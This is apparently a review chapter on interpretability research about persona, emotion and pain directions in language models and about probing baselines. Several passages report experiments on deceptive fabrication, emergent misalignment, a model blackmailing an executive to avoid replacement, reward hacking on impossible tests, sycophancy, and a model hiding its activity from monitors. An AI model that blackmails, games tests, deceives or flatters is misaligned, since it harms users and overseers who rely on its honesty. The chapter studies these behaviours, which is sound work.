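Few scenarios led to spontaneous fabrication. In those that did, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions of the same size made 35% honest, so part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

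The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token in layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 and 0.01. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the two directions may be more similar. If they aren't, the model has at least two largely separate directions that can make it more or less deceptive, and only one of them comes from instructions. These results are from one model, in scenarios written by another model.

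Finetuning produces a second kind of uninstructed trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats persona vectors as the mechanism behind emergent misalignment. It argues that training shifts the model along an existing "evil" direction because this is easier than learning a narrow habit. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) suggests that a single persona vector captures only part of the change. It compares a model before and after finetuning on risky financial advice and finds, without labels, the feature most responsible for the new behaviour. That feature was closer to the persona directions than any other feature was, but its cosine similarity with them was only about 0.17.

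Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, provides stronger evidence of a shared basis by using a better-controlled contrast. In the usual method, the two sets of answers differ in content as well as in the instruction before them. Nadaf generated each answer once, under a neutral prompt, then ran the model on it twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference in the activations over it had to come from the description of the speaker.

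Nadaf computed four directions from these differences for each of four subjects, and the results overlapped far more across subjects than expected by chance. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the shared directions throughout finetuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the drop to zero may partly reflect how little it learned from the training. That objection doesn't apply to the reverse test, in which adding the persona directions to a model without the finetuning made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

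## 171 emotions defined by generated stories

Persona vectors come from a model that acts out a trait on instruction. Researchers can also have a model write stories about people who have a trait or feeling, then record its activations as it reads them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) did this for 171 emotions, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the generator model and the subject model. They ran more kinds of tests on the resulting directions than any study described so far, including tests of whether the directions change what the model does.

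### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or an eviction notice. Each story was about a paragraph long. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, body language, dialogue and thoughts. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream activations from the 50th token of each story onwards. Most of their results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The vector for an emotion e is

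vₑ = (I − PPᵀ)(μₑ − μ̄)

Here μₑ is the average over the emotion's 1,200 stories and μ̄ is the average over all the emotions. The columns of P are the top principal components of the model's activations on emotionless dialogues, enough to explain half the variance. Multiplying by I − PPᵀ removes the part of the vector along those components.

| Step | What it should remove | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
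| Use the same topics for every emotion | Subject matter, such as neighbours or scholarships | Events the writer adds to suit the emotion |
| Ban the emotion's name and synonyms | A direction for the word itself | Other typical vocabulary, such as shaking hands |
| Start averaging at the 50th token | Openings in which the emotion isn't clear yet | Anything typical of the rest of the story |
| Subtract the mean over emotions | What all the stories share, such as narrative style | Anything typical of one emotion's stories |
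| Project out the neutral components | Variation that also occurs in unemotional text | Habits that occur only in fiction |

In the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published, the characters' situations can differ greatly even when the topic is the same. One topic is finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the happy version, a man whistles through a perfect morning and buys the ring. In the desperate version, his rent cheque has bounced and he has come to pawn his belongings. In the guilty version, he pawned the ring himself on a trip to Las Vegas.

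Banning the emotion words also pushes the writer towards physical symptoms. Characters wipe their sweaty palms on their jeans in the sample stories for nervousness, desperation and guilt. The neutral dialogues can't correct for this, because they are conversations with an AI assistant about code, facts and office work, and don't describe physical symptoms.

As with the five moral foundations, subtracting the mean forces the vectors to add up to zero, but with 171 vectors of equal length, the average cosine similarity between pairs is only about −0.006. The subtraction also removes anything that all the emotions have in common, and the later study of 1,036 pairs of opposites raises doubts about whether other emotions make a good contrast set.

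The stories seem to express the right emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude write 205,200 new stories from the same prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion and that none of the 300 used its name.

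### Passages, words and scenarios

The weakest test is to find the passages in ordinary documents and conversations whose activations project furthest onto each vector. Sofroniew and colleagues report that these passages illustrate the right emotion. Hollowell repeated the search over 47,274 documents with vectors from the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. The emotional parts of a passage usually scored high, but for 90 of the 171 vectors the highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a word like "the". About two-thirds of random directions also scored highest on such tokens, so this is partly a general feature of extreme scores.

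Hollowell also found two more serious problems. First, most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both. Second, the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors made up 320 places, but only 72 distinct tokens filled them. Hollowell says that among these top passages, the fear vectors act as a single detector of racing hearts. One might expect this from stories that show fear through the body.

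A second test multiplies each vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for the next token. In Claude, the "guilty" vector raised the scores of "guilt", "conscience" and "shame", and the "desperate" vector raised those of "urgent" and "bankrupt". The stories never name their emotions, so this is fair evidence that the vectors are connected to the emotions' names. The results were noisier in Gemma, where the "loving" vector raised the score of "tenderness" but also those of "goofy" and a rare Chinese character.

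Next, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's dog of 14 years has died, and in another, someone is breaking into the user's flat. They read the activations at the last token before the model's reply, and the vector for the implied emotion generally scored high. The "loving" vector rose for every message, probably because the model was about to write something kind.

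This test has had mixed results in other models. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, used Llama 3.1 8B and found that the intended emotion scored highest of the 12 for nine of the messages. In Hollowell's base model, it never scored highest. Some vectors scored high whatever the message said, and after Hollowell corrected for this, the intended emotion was in the top 15 every time. Hollowell doesn't count this as a success, because the correction came after the planned test had failed. Hollowell also read the activations at the end of the user's message, where results were weaker in the original study too.

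### Changing only a number

A message about a dead dog contains words that also suit sad stories, so a detector of sad vocabulary might pass the tests above. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote templates in which only a number changes. In one, the user has taken a dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose increased from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector's score rose and the "calm" vector's score fell.

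In a harder version, the user says they feel great and the pain is gone, then asks for more Tylenol. The prompts differ only in whether the user took 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two, but in later layers the "terrified" vector scored higher for the larger dose. Since the user is equally cheerful in both prompts, the model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

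Hong tested six templates with four emotions each in the Llama model. The trend went in the expected direction in 19 of the 24 cases and was strong in 20, so at least one strong trend went in the opposite direction.

This is the study's best evidence that the vectors respond to more than the stories' vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that they respond to emotion, because stories about terrified people are also full of danger, so a vector made from them could represent danger and still respond to the dose.

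### Steering preferences

As a first check, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model by adding an emotion vector while it completed "He feels", and the matching emotion word became more likely. When they steered its answer to "What just happened?", the model generally replied that it had no context for the question, and it didn't invent events from the stories.

The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect the model's stated preferences between activities. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables scored 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They also recorded how strongly each activity's description activated each vector. Across the 64 activities, the correlation between activation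 and Elo score was 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

To test whether the vectors cause preferences, the researchers steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's vector had predicted preference beforehand.

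The effect is large, but part of it may come from the model misreading the activity. The experiment used a steering strength of 0.5 times the typical length of an activation. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people with "blissful" added at 0.3, the model called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter, so a model that prefers this option at that strength may no longer be choosing fraud.

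The result is also better evidence about pleasantness in general than about 171 separate emotions. A language model's ratings of each emotion's pleasantness had a correlation of 0.76 with how well the emotion's vector tracked preference.

Hong's replication found similar correlations with preference but different steering effects. In Llama, the correlation with preference was 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile", but steering with "content" lowered the activities' scores by 4.6 points and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Only three of 35 emotions had an effect in the expected direction, and the correlation that was 0.85 in the original study was −0.962 in the replication.

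Hong treats the strength of this correlation as confirmation that the vectors affect preferences. They may, but a shift of 4.6 points changes an even choice by less than one percentage point, and the shift is in the wrong direction. Hong attributes this to positive steering making Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly, which outweighed the gains for pleasant ones. An earlier run without the unsafe activities produced shifts in the expected direction. The layer may also matter, because Hong steered at a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several middle layers and found that steering elsewhere had little effect.

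### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude during tests of misbehaviour. In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant that learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version recognises the test so often that it does not blackmail anyone.

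In the reward hacking evaluation, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, but no legitimate solution can pass them all. In one task, the model must write a function that sums a list of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced, so the model can cheat by using a shortcut that fails on other lists.

The table shows how often the model misbehaved in one blackmail scenario and on the list task when steered at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength used in the preference experiment.

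| Behaviour | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Reward hacking | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Reward hacking | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, increasing the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same increase for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

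Adding different emotions at the same strength can have opposite effects, so these effects aren't just the result of disturbing the model. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so pleasantness doesn't explain the effects either. Anger raised the blackmail rate at low strength and lowered it at high strength, where the model emailed the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. The researchers don't count that as blackmail, so a lower rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

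The steered transcripts also differ in tone. With "calm" subtracted, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." before it cheated. It cheated just as often on the list task with "desperate" added, but its reasoning showed no clear signs of emotion, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the emotion's influence.

To test sycophancy, the researchers used conversations in which a user makes an unlikely claim. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings "a profound gift". With "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them in capitals to see a psychiatrist. A direction for kind language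 could produce much of the "loving" result, and much of the moral directions' results too.

*Gemotions*, the one attempt to repeat the blackmail result in an open model, was inconclusive. It used a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B and 171,000 stories written by a Gemini model. Gemma blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The rates are in the expected order, and the project presents this as evidence of a causal effect. But with only 100 trials per condition, even the largest gap, nine points, isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

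### Pleasantness and intensity

Psychologists often arrange emotions along two axes, *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is) and *arousal* (how intense or activated it is). Fury, for example, has low valence and high arousal. To look for these axes in Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the 171 vectors. The first component accounts for roughly 27% of the variation and runs from fear to joy. The second accounts for roughly 14% and runs from calm or reflective states to angry and playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 psychological study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with their ratings of arousal.

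They call this a sanity check and expect that much simpler representations of the stories, or even of the emotion words, would show a similar structure. The later tests with fixed word vectors examine this expectation. Still, other researchers have repeated this part of the study more often than any other. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models each write a set of stories, then ran both models on both sets.

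| Subject model | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B | Apertus 8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus 8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The results in the last four rows look slightly better than they should because they come from the best layer in each case. They are also based on only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the first two rows.

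Valence replicates well, but not always at the same depth. In Apertus, it was absent from the first half of the layers. In Gemma 4 E4B with Apertus's stories, it peaked in the first half, fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42 and only partly recovered. Someone who followed the rule of reading two-thirds of the way through the layers could have concluded that Gemma had no valence axis.

Arousal is much less reliable. Both small models showed it more clearly with Gemma's stories than with Apertus's, so the result depends at least partly on which model wrote the stories. In *Gemotions*, the second component separated stubborn and spiteful emotions from serene and nostalgic ones, which isn't quite arousal.

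Hollowell doesn't count the correlation of 0.67 as a replication, although it looks like a perfect one. When the analysis was repeated with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. The correlation also changed sign from layer to layer before layer 27 of 46. Arousal is clearly present in the later layers when all 171 emotions are used, but a property that depends this much on the word list is a weak basis for claims about how the model organises emotion.

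### Emotion or situation

Situational details, such as the bounced rent cheque in the pawn shop story, also affect how the steering results can be interpreted. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may represent situations that people describe in emotional language. On this view, the "desperate" vector partly represents having few options left, and adding it makes the model continue the text as a character in that position would.

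Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell once it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented the proof, which was wrong. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer odd for an emotion, but people are often satisfied with wrong answers they think are right, so this episode fits both interpretations.

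The general objection is stronger, and the steering experiments can't rule it out, because a direction for running out of options would also increase blackmail and cheating. Using the same topics for every emotion helps a little, since Claude wrote both calm and desperate stories about an eviction notice. But Claude could still make the calm character's circumstances easier. A better test would also keep the circumstances the same, using two people with the same bounced cheque and the same choices, one desperate and one calm.

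Peiris proposes a different test that would measure the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic's report describes those episodes with SAE features for concealment and manipulation, but gives no emotion scores. If the emotion vectors barely activate there, a monitor for desperation would miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

Sofroniew and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that details of the stories probably still affect the vectors, and that the stories may favour stereotyped or explicit displays of emotion. They also say they can't be certain that the vectors capture all of the intended emotions, or only those.

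### One word, several directions

The stories also define anger or sadness in a particular sense, as the emotion that matters for the next few words. When a frightened user writes to Claude, the vectors reflect fear during the user's message and something calmer or warmer just before the reply. In eight conversations designed to separate the two, scores at the end of the user's message and just before the reply correlated at only 0.11.

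Other texts about the same emotions give different directions. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion resembled the story vectors, but those for the other speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to them. Adding the current speaker's "angry" vector made the model sound angry, while adding the other speaker's "angry" vector made it apologise.

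The researchers then tried dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, such as someone who loses a promotion and stays outwardly calm. The vector for hidden anger had very little in common with the story vector for anger. It was active on denials such as "I am not angry", and adding the hidden-desperation vector made a character say "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down." The researchers concluded that these vectors represent hiding an emotion more than having one. Anyone who wants a direction for anger therefore has to decide whether the examples should show anger openly, hide it or describe it in someone else.

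The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state, one that the model would represent for a character even while the character talks about something else. They found no evidence of one. A classifier for 15 emotions was 39–83% accurate across five kinds of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing, but its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages it scored highest had little emotional content. It had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The model might still represent a lasting state in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or it might look back at earlier text whenever a character's mood becomes relevant.

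Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead the model to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion might. They don't claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares this limited claim with what emotions do in animals and people, and finds the evidence mixed. Claude's representations change its output, but they don't cause the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions do in living things.

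## The emotion and pain tests repeated with fixed word vectors

Stories about desperate people tend to mention debts, arrests and divorces, even when the word "desperate" never appears. A direction computed from such stories may represent this vocabulary, and most of the emotion tests would not reveal it. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeats the decoding tests without a language model to measure how well vocabulary alone does.

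### Decoding without a language model

Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, three public collections. Each collection gives every word a fixed list of 300 numbers, learned from the words that occur near it in news and encyclopedia text. The vector for a sentence or story is the average of its words' vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" therefore get the same vector, and "sharp" contributes the same numbers to "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz kept the methods for computing and scoring directions as close as possible to the originals.

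An average like this can't use context, so Barenholtz treats its score as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve. The paper also applies the method to places and dates. Averaged vectors of names explained 42–59% of the variation in coordinates and years of death, compared with 78–88% for a Llama 2 model's activations.

### Twelve emotions in stories that don't name them

Sofroniew and colleagues published only samples of their stories, so Barenholtz used a set that Foluso Ogunlana had generated from the same prompt. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the texts, which covered 12 emotions and 100 topics. Ogunlana discarded 493 of the 1,300 texts, almost all because they named an emotion, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. Barenholtz computed the directions from texts on 75 of the topics and tested them on 188 stories about the other 25.

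The story direction follows the original method. The name direction uses no stories; it is the static vector for the emotion's name minus the average vector for the other eleven names. The AUROC compares each emotion's stories with all the other stories, and the accuracy is the share of stories that score highest on the right emotion.

| Static vectors | AUROC, story direction | AUROC, name direction | Accuracy, story direction | Accuracy, name direction |
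|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Guessing is 8.3% accurate, and always choosing the most common emotion is 11.2% accurate. The name alone accounts for about three quarters of the story direction's lead over guessing in AUROC and a little over half of its lead in accuracy.

A concept's name can help to sort stories that never use it, because the stories still contain words that usually appear near the name. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) conveys grief through a table set for two, cold coffee, a man's photo and a small urn. People use both "urn" and "grief" when they write about deaths, so the two words have similar static vectors. Suppose these vectors had only two numbers, with "grief" at (0.9, 0.1) and "rage" at (0.1, 0.9). If these are the only emotions, the name direction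 for grief is (0.8, −0.8). Let "urn" be (0.8, 0.2), "photo" (0.5, 0.3) and "coffee" (0.2, 0.4). Their average is (0.5, 0.3), which scores 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.16 for grief and −0.16 for rage.

Barenholtz found the same thing in Reddit comments, whose writers had not been told to avoid emotion words. On comments that people had labelled using 27 emotion categories, story-style directions had an average AUROC of 0.79–0.82. After Barenholtz removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, the average was still 0.78–0.81.

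Barenholtz didn't run a language model on the 709 stories, so the results don't show how much better one would do. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares both kinds of method on the same texts, with ten emotions. A probe on a language model's activations was 63.6% accurate, compared with 54.6% for weighted word counts, 54.5% for a probe on the vectors that enter the model's first layer, and 10% for guessing. The model's later processing therefore added only about 9 of the 54 percentage points by which the activation probe beat guessing. Counting words also came close to the best detectors in AxBench.

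Keeman, a clinical psychologist, tried more carefully to remove emotional vocabulary, writing 96 vignettes without emotion words or descriptions of feelings and giving each a neutral counterpart. In six models, probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral ones perfectly. In classifying the vignettes by eight emotions, the probes had an AUROC 1–7% lower than on texts with emotion words. The results support Keeman's conclusion that the models don't merely detect keywords.

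But keywords are only part of the vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) later expanded the set to 192 pairs. In the emotional version of one pair, a father discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. That version includes "zero balance" and "withdrawal", while the neutral version has "deposits" and a balance that had "grown". A standard sentiment tool found about three times as much negative vocabulary in the emotional versions as in the neutral ones, partly because of words such as "death" and "died". Keeman's probing study used word lists as its baseline, and averaged static vectors would be a harder baseline to beat.

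### Two hundred sentences about pain

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They had first searched three models for SAE features that reliably track pain and found none. Their main data set therefore defines pain with 200 first-person sentences, each followed by "I feel:", as in "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Half describe pain in a broad sense that includes physical injury, grief, humiliation, acting against one's values and repeated failure. The other half describe fear, negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations or neutral facts.

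The pain direction is the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for these controls. As in the emotion study, the researchers then removed the main components of variation in unrelated text, using the control sentences as that text. They made a second data set with a rigid template, in which only one or two words differ between categories.

The table gives the AUROC on sentences not used to compute the direction. The first column gives results for classifiers based on surface features such as keywords, and comes from an independent review of the study.

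| Comparison | Surface features | Averaged static vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and controls, free wording | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain and controls, rigid template | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Pain and everyday statements | not tested | 0.82–0.88 | separated in every model |
| Pain and intense positive experiences | not tested | 0.66–0.71 | separated in every model |

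The reviewers had concluded from their classifiers' low scores that vocabulary couldn't explain the separation. Static vectors close about half of the gap between those classifiers and the language models, but a substantial gap remains. With free wording, the best static vectors misrank about 12% of pairs, compared with about 2% for the median language model.

The static vectors were worst at separating intense positive experiences from pain, presumably because descriptions of agony and elation share words for intensity. Tagliabue and colleagues report that the language models separated the two but don't give the AUROC, so the size of the gap between the language models and the static vectors is unknown.

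Averaged static vectors did pass a test that seems to require more understanding. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences that describe an injury and state that it doesn't hurt. On a scale where pain sentences score about 0.7 and controls about −0.7, these sentences scored −0.4 to 0.3 in the language models and −0.67 to −0.07 with static vectors. The test therefore can't rule out that vocabulary explains the language models' scores.

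### How the contrast set defines pain

Tagliabue and colleagues wanted a direction for pain that was separate from general unpleasantness. With their original method, the pain direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the negative-emotion direction. But they had computed the pain direction by subtracting the average of all the controls, and the other directions by subtracting only the neutral sentences. In a revised version, they recomputed every direction with the same contrast set.

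| What is subtracted | Pain and fear, language models | Pain and fear, static vectors | Pain and negative emotion, language models | Pain and negative emotion, static vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral for the others | 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.23 |
| Neutral sentences for all | 0.58 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Controls for all | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

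When the contrast set is neutral sentences, pain is closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear is (0.66). The models are the same in every row.

A simplified calculation that skips removing the main components gives similar figures. Suppose that pain, fear, negative emotions and bad events each add one unit of shared unpleasantness, u, to a neutral sentence, plus one unit of something specific to them. Bodily sensations add only their own specific part. Pain is then u + p and fear is u + f. If all these parts are perpendicular, the cosine between pain and fear is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

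Each of the five controls makes up a fifth of the pooled average, which is 0.6u + 0.2(f + e + w + b). Here e, w and b are the specific parts of negative emotions, bad events and bodily sensations. Subtracting this average from pain gives

0.4u + p − 0.2(f + e + w + b)

The cosine of this direction with u + f is 0.2/(1.15 × 1.41), or about 0.12. Pain and fear have as much in common as before, but the subtraction removed most of the shared unpleasantness from the pain direction and turned it slightly away from fear.

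Either contrast set can be useful. Subtracting the pooled controls suits a detector meant to ignore frightening text. But the resulting low cosine is not evidence that the model represents pain separately from other unpleasant states. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that pain shares a large component with fear and negative emotion, and base their argument on what remains after that component is removed. Fixed word vectors leave a similar remainder, so their remainder could also come from the words in the sentences.

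The subtraction did little to remove sadness because the contrast set left it out. The researchers used mainly anger and disgust as negative emotions, to avoid overlap with sadness. The cosine between pain and sadness was 0.38 in the language models, the largest overlap that remained, and 0.10–0.19 with static vectors.

### What the averages don't reproduce

After Barenholtz's test, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own with four sets of static vectors. They found almost the same AUROC for pain, 0.84–0.88, but argue that a real equivalent of the pain direction would also have to share its other properties.

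One such property is agreement between data sets. The directions from the free and templated sentences had a cosine of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14–0.30 with static vectors. This is good evidence that the models do more than average the vectors of individual words. But the researchers read the activations just after "I feel:", so part of the agreement may come from the model preparing to output a word for the same feeling in both cases.

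The test also covered 420 short conversations, scored in standard deviations from the average conversation. Conversations where the user mistreats the model, for example by insulting it or rejecting its work, scored 0.43 on the pain direction. Those where the user describes their own suffering scored −0.60. The gap was 1.03, while static vectors gave gaps between −0.44 and 0.30. But the two kinds of conversation also differ in subject, since one is about hostility and the other about grief, abuse or illness.

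The most convincing reply comes from a test that kept the wording nearly constant. The researchers rewrote 60 hostile messages so that users aimed the same words at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The pain score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the kind of message, and for each kind it fell in at least 22 of the 25 models. The fear and negative emotion scores fell much less. Vocabulary can't easily explain this, because the words that changed were mostly pronouns.

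It is less clear that the result concerns pain. Conversations in which users offered the model praise, compassion or validation scored −0.03, compared with −0.35 for neutral conversations and 0.43 for mistreatment. Kind messages therefore raised the score above the neutral level about 40% as much as hostile ones did, which suggests that the direction partly responds to the model being addressed personally. Conversations about users' migraines, broken arms or kidney stones scored −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories and below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues interpret the low scores for users' suffering as a sign that the direction tracks the pain of whoever replies next. However, users' physical pain also scored near the bottom with static vectors.

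Whatever the explanation, the direction would work poorly for detecting a user's pain. The example sentences define pain from the speaker's point of view, and Claude's emotion vectors similarly differed between the current speaker and the other person.

### How far the argument reaches

Barenholtz's argument against relying on decoding has four steps:

1. An average of static vectors contains only fixed associations between words.
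2. Directions computed from these averages can sort texts by emotion and separate pain from controls.
3. If word associations are enough to pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a language model has anything more.
4. Decoding results alone therefore don't show that a model represents emotion or pain in a stronger sense.

The claim about averages is true by construction, but word associations can be part of meaning. A vector that places "urn" near "grief" captures something true about grief. Someone who counts such associations as part of the concept could conclude that grief is easy to learn from text, and that language models and static vectors both capture some of the concept.

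The evidence that averages of fixed word vectors pass these tests is stronger for pain than for emotion. Barenholtz used the original pain sentences, but the emotion stories came from a different and much smaller model. Those stories also covered 12 emotions instead of 171, with at most one story per emotion and topic instead of 12. For both tests, passing means scoring well above chance, and the language models scored higher than the averages on pain.

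When fixed word vectors match a language model's score on a test, that score alone isn't evidence that the model uses more than word associations. The model may still use more, because two systems can reach the same score in different ways. Barenholtz leaves this open, saying the models' advantage could reflect either richer associations or something of a different kind.

The argument doesn't cover tests in which the wording stays nearly constant, such as the Tylenol messages that differ only in the dose. An average of static vectors would barely change between those messages, and Barenholtz says it can't be used to test these cases. The self-insults are a similar case.

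The other is steering, since static vectors have no output to steer. Barenholtz expects the best evidence about models to come from these two sources. But steering alone doesn't rule out vocabulary as the explanation. Keeman points out that when the "desperate" vector makes a model cheat more, it may be acting on a representation of desperation, on the words associated with "desperate", or on both.

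### Control tasks and unused information

Researchers had worried about what probes learn long before anyone computed a pain direction. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each distinct word a random label from the same 45 categories, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined

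selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech, but it also memorised 92.8% of the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points and its accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. One of Hewitt and Liang's own results also gives some reason to doubt it. Their probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but less selective, perhaps because each word is easier to identify from the first layer. The representation can therefore affect how easily a probe memorises.

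Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them by assigning random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, to check for a suspected shortcut in which a probe reads only the position.

A control task tests whether the probe is too flexible, while static vectors test whether the words alone are enough to predict the label. The ten-emotion study shows why passing one check isn't enough. When the training labels were shuffled, the probe's accuracy fell to 10.6%, 53 points below its accuracy with the real labels. But a classifier using only word counts came within 9 points of the probe's real accuracy. Random labels are also less informative for new stories than for words, because memorising the labels of old stories doesn't help a probe predict the random label of a new one.

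Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. Suppose the model's final activation contains the correct answer Z, which is 0 or 1, and the model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activation would be right every time even though the model would be right only half the time.

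In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to how much a model uses a concept. They calculated how sensitive the model's prediction error is to changes along the directions a probe finds, compared with random directions, and subtracted the same figure for a control task. They did this for 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of names, at 19 points in the training of two small models. Probe scores usually kept rising, but for several concepts the sensitivity peaked and then fell. A concept can therefore remain easy to decode while the model's predictions become less sensitive to it.

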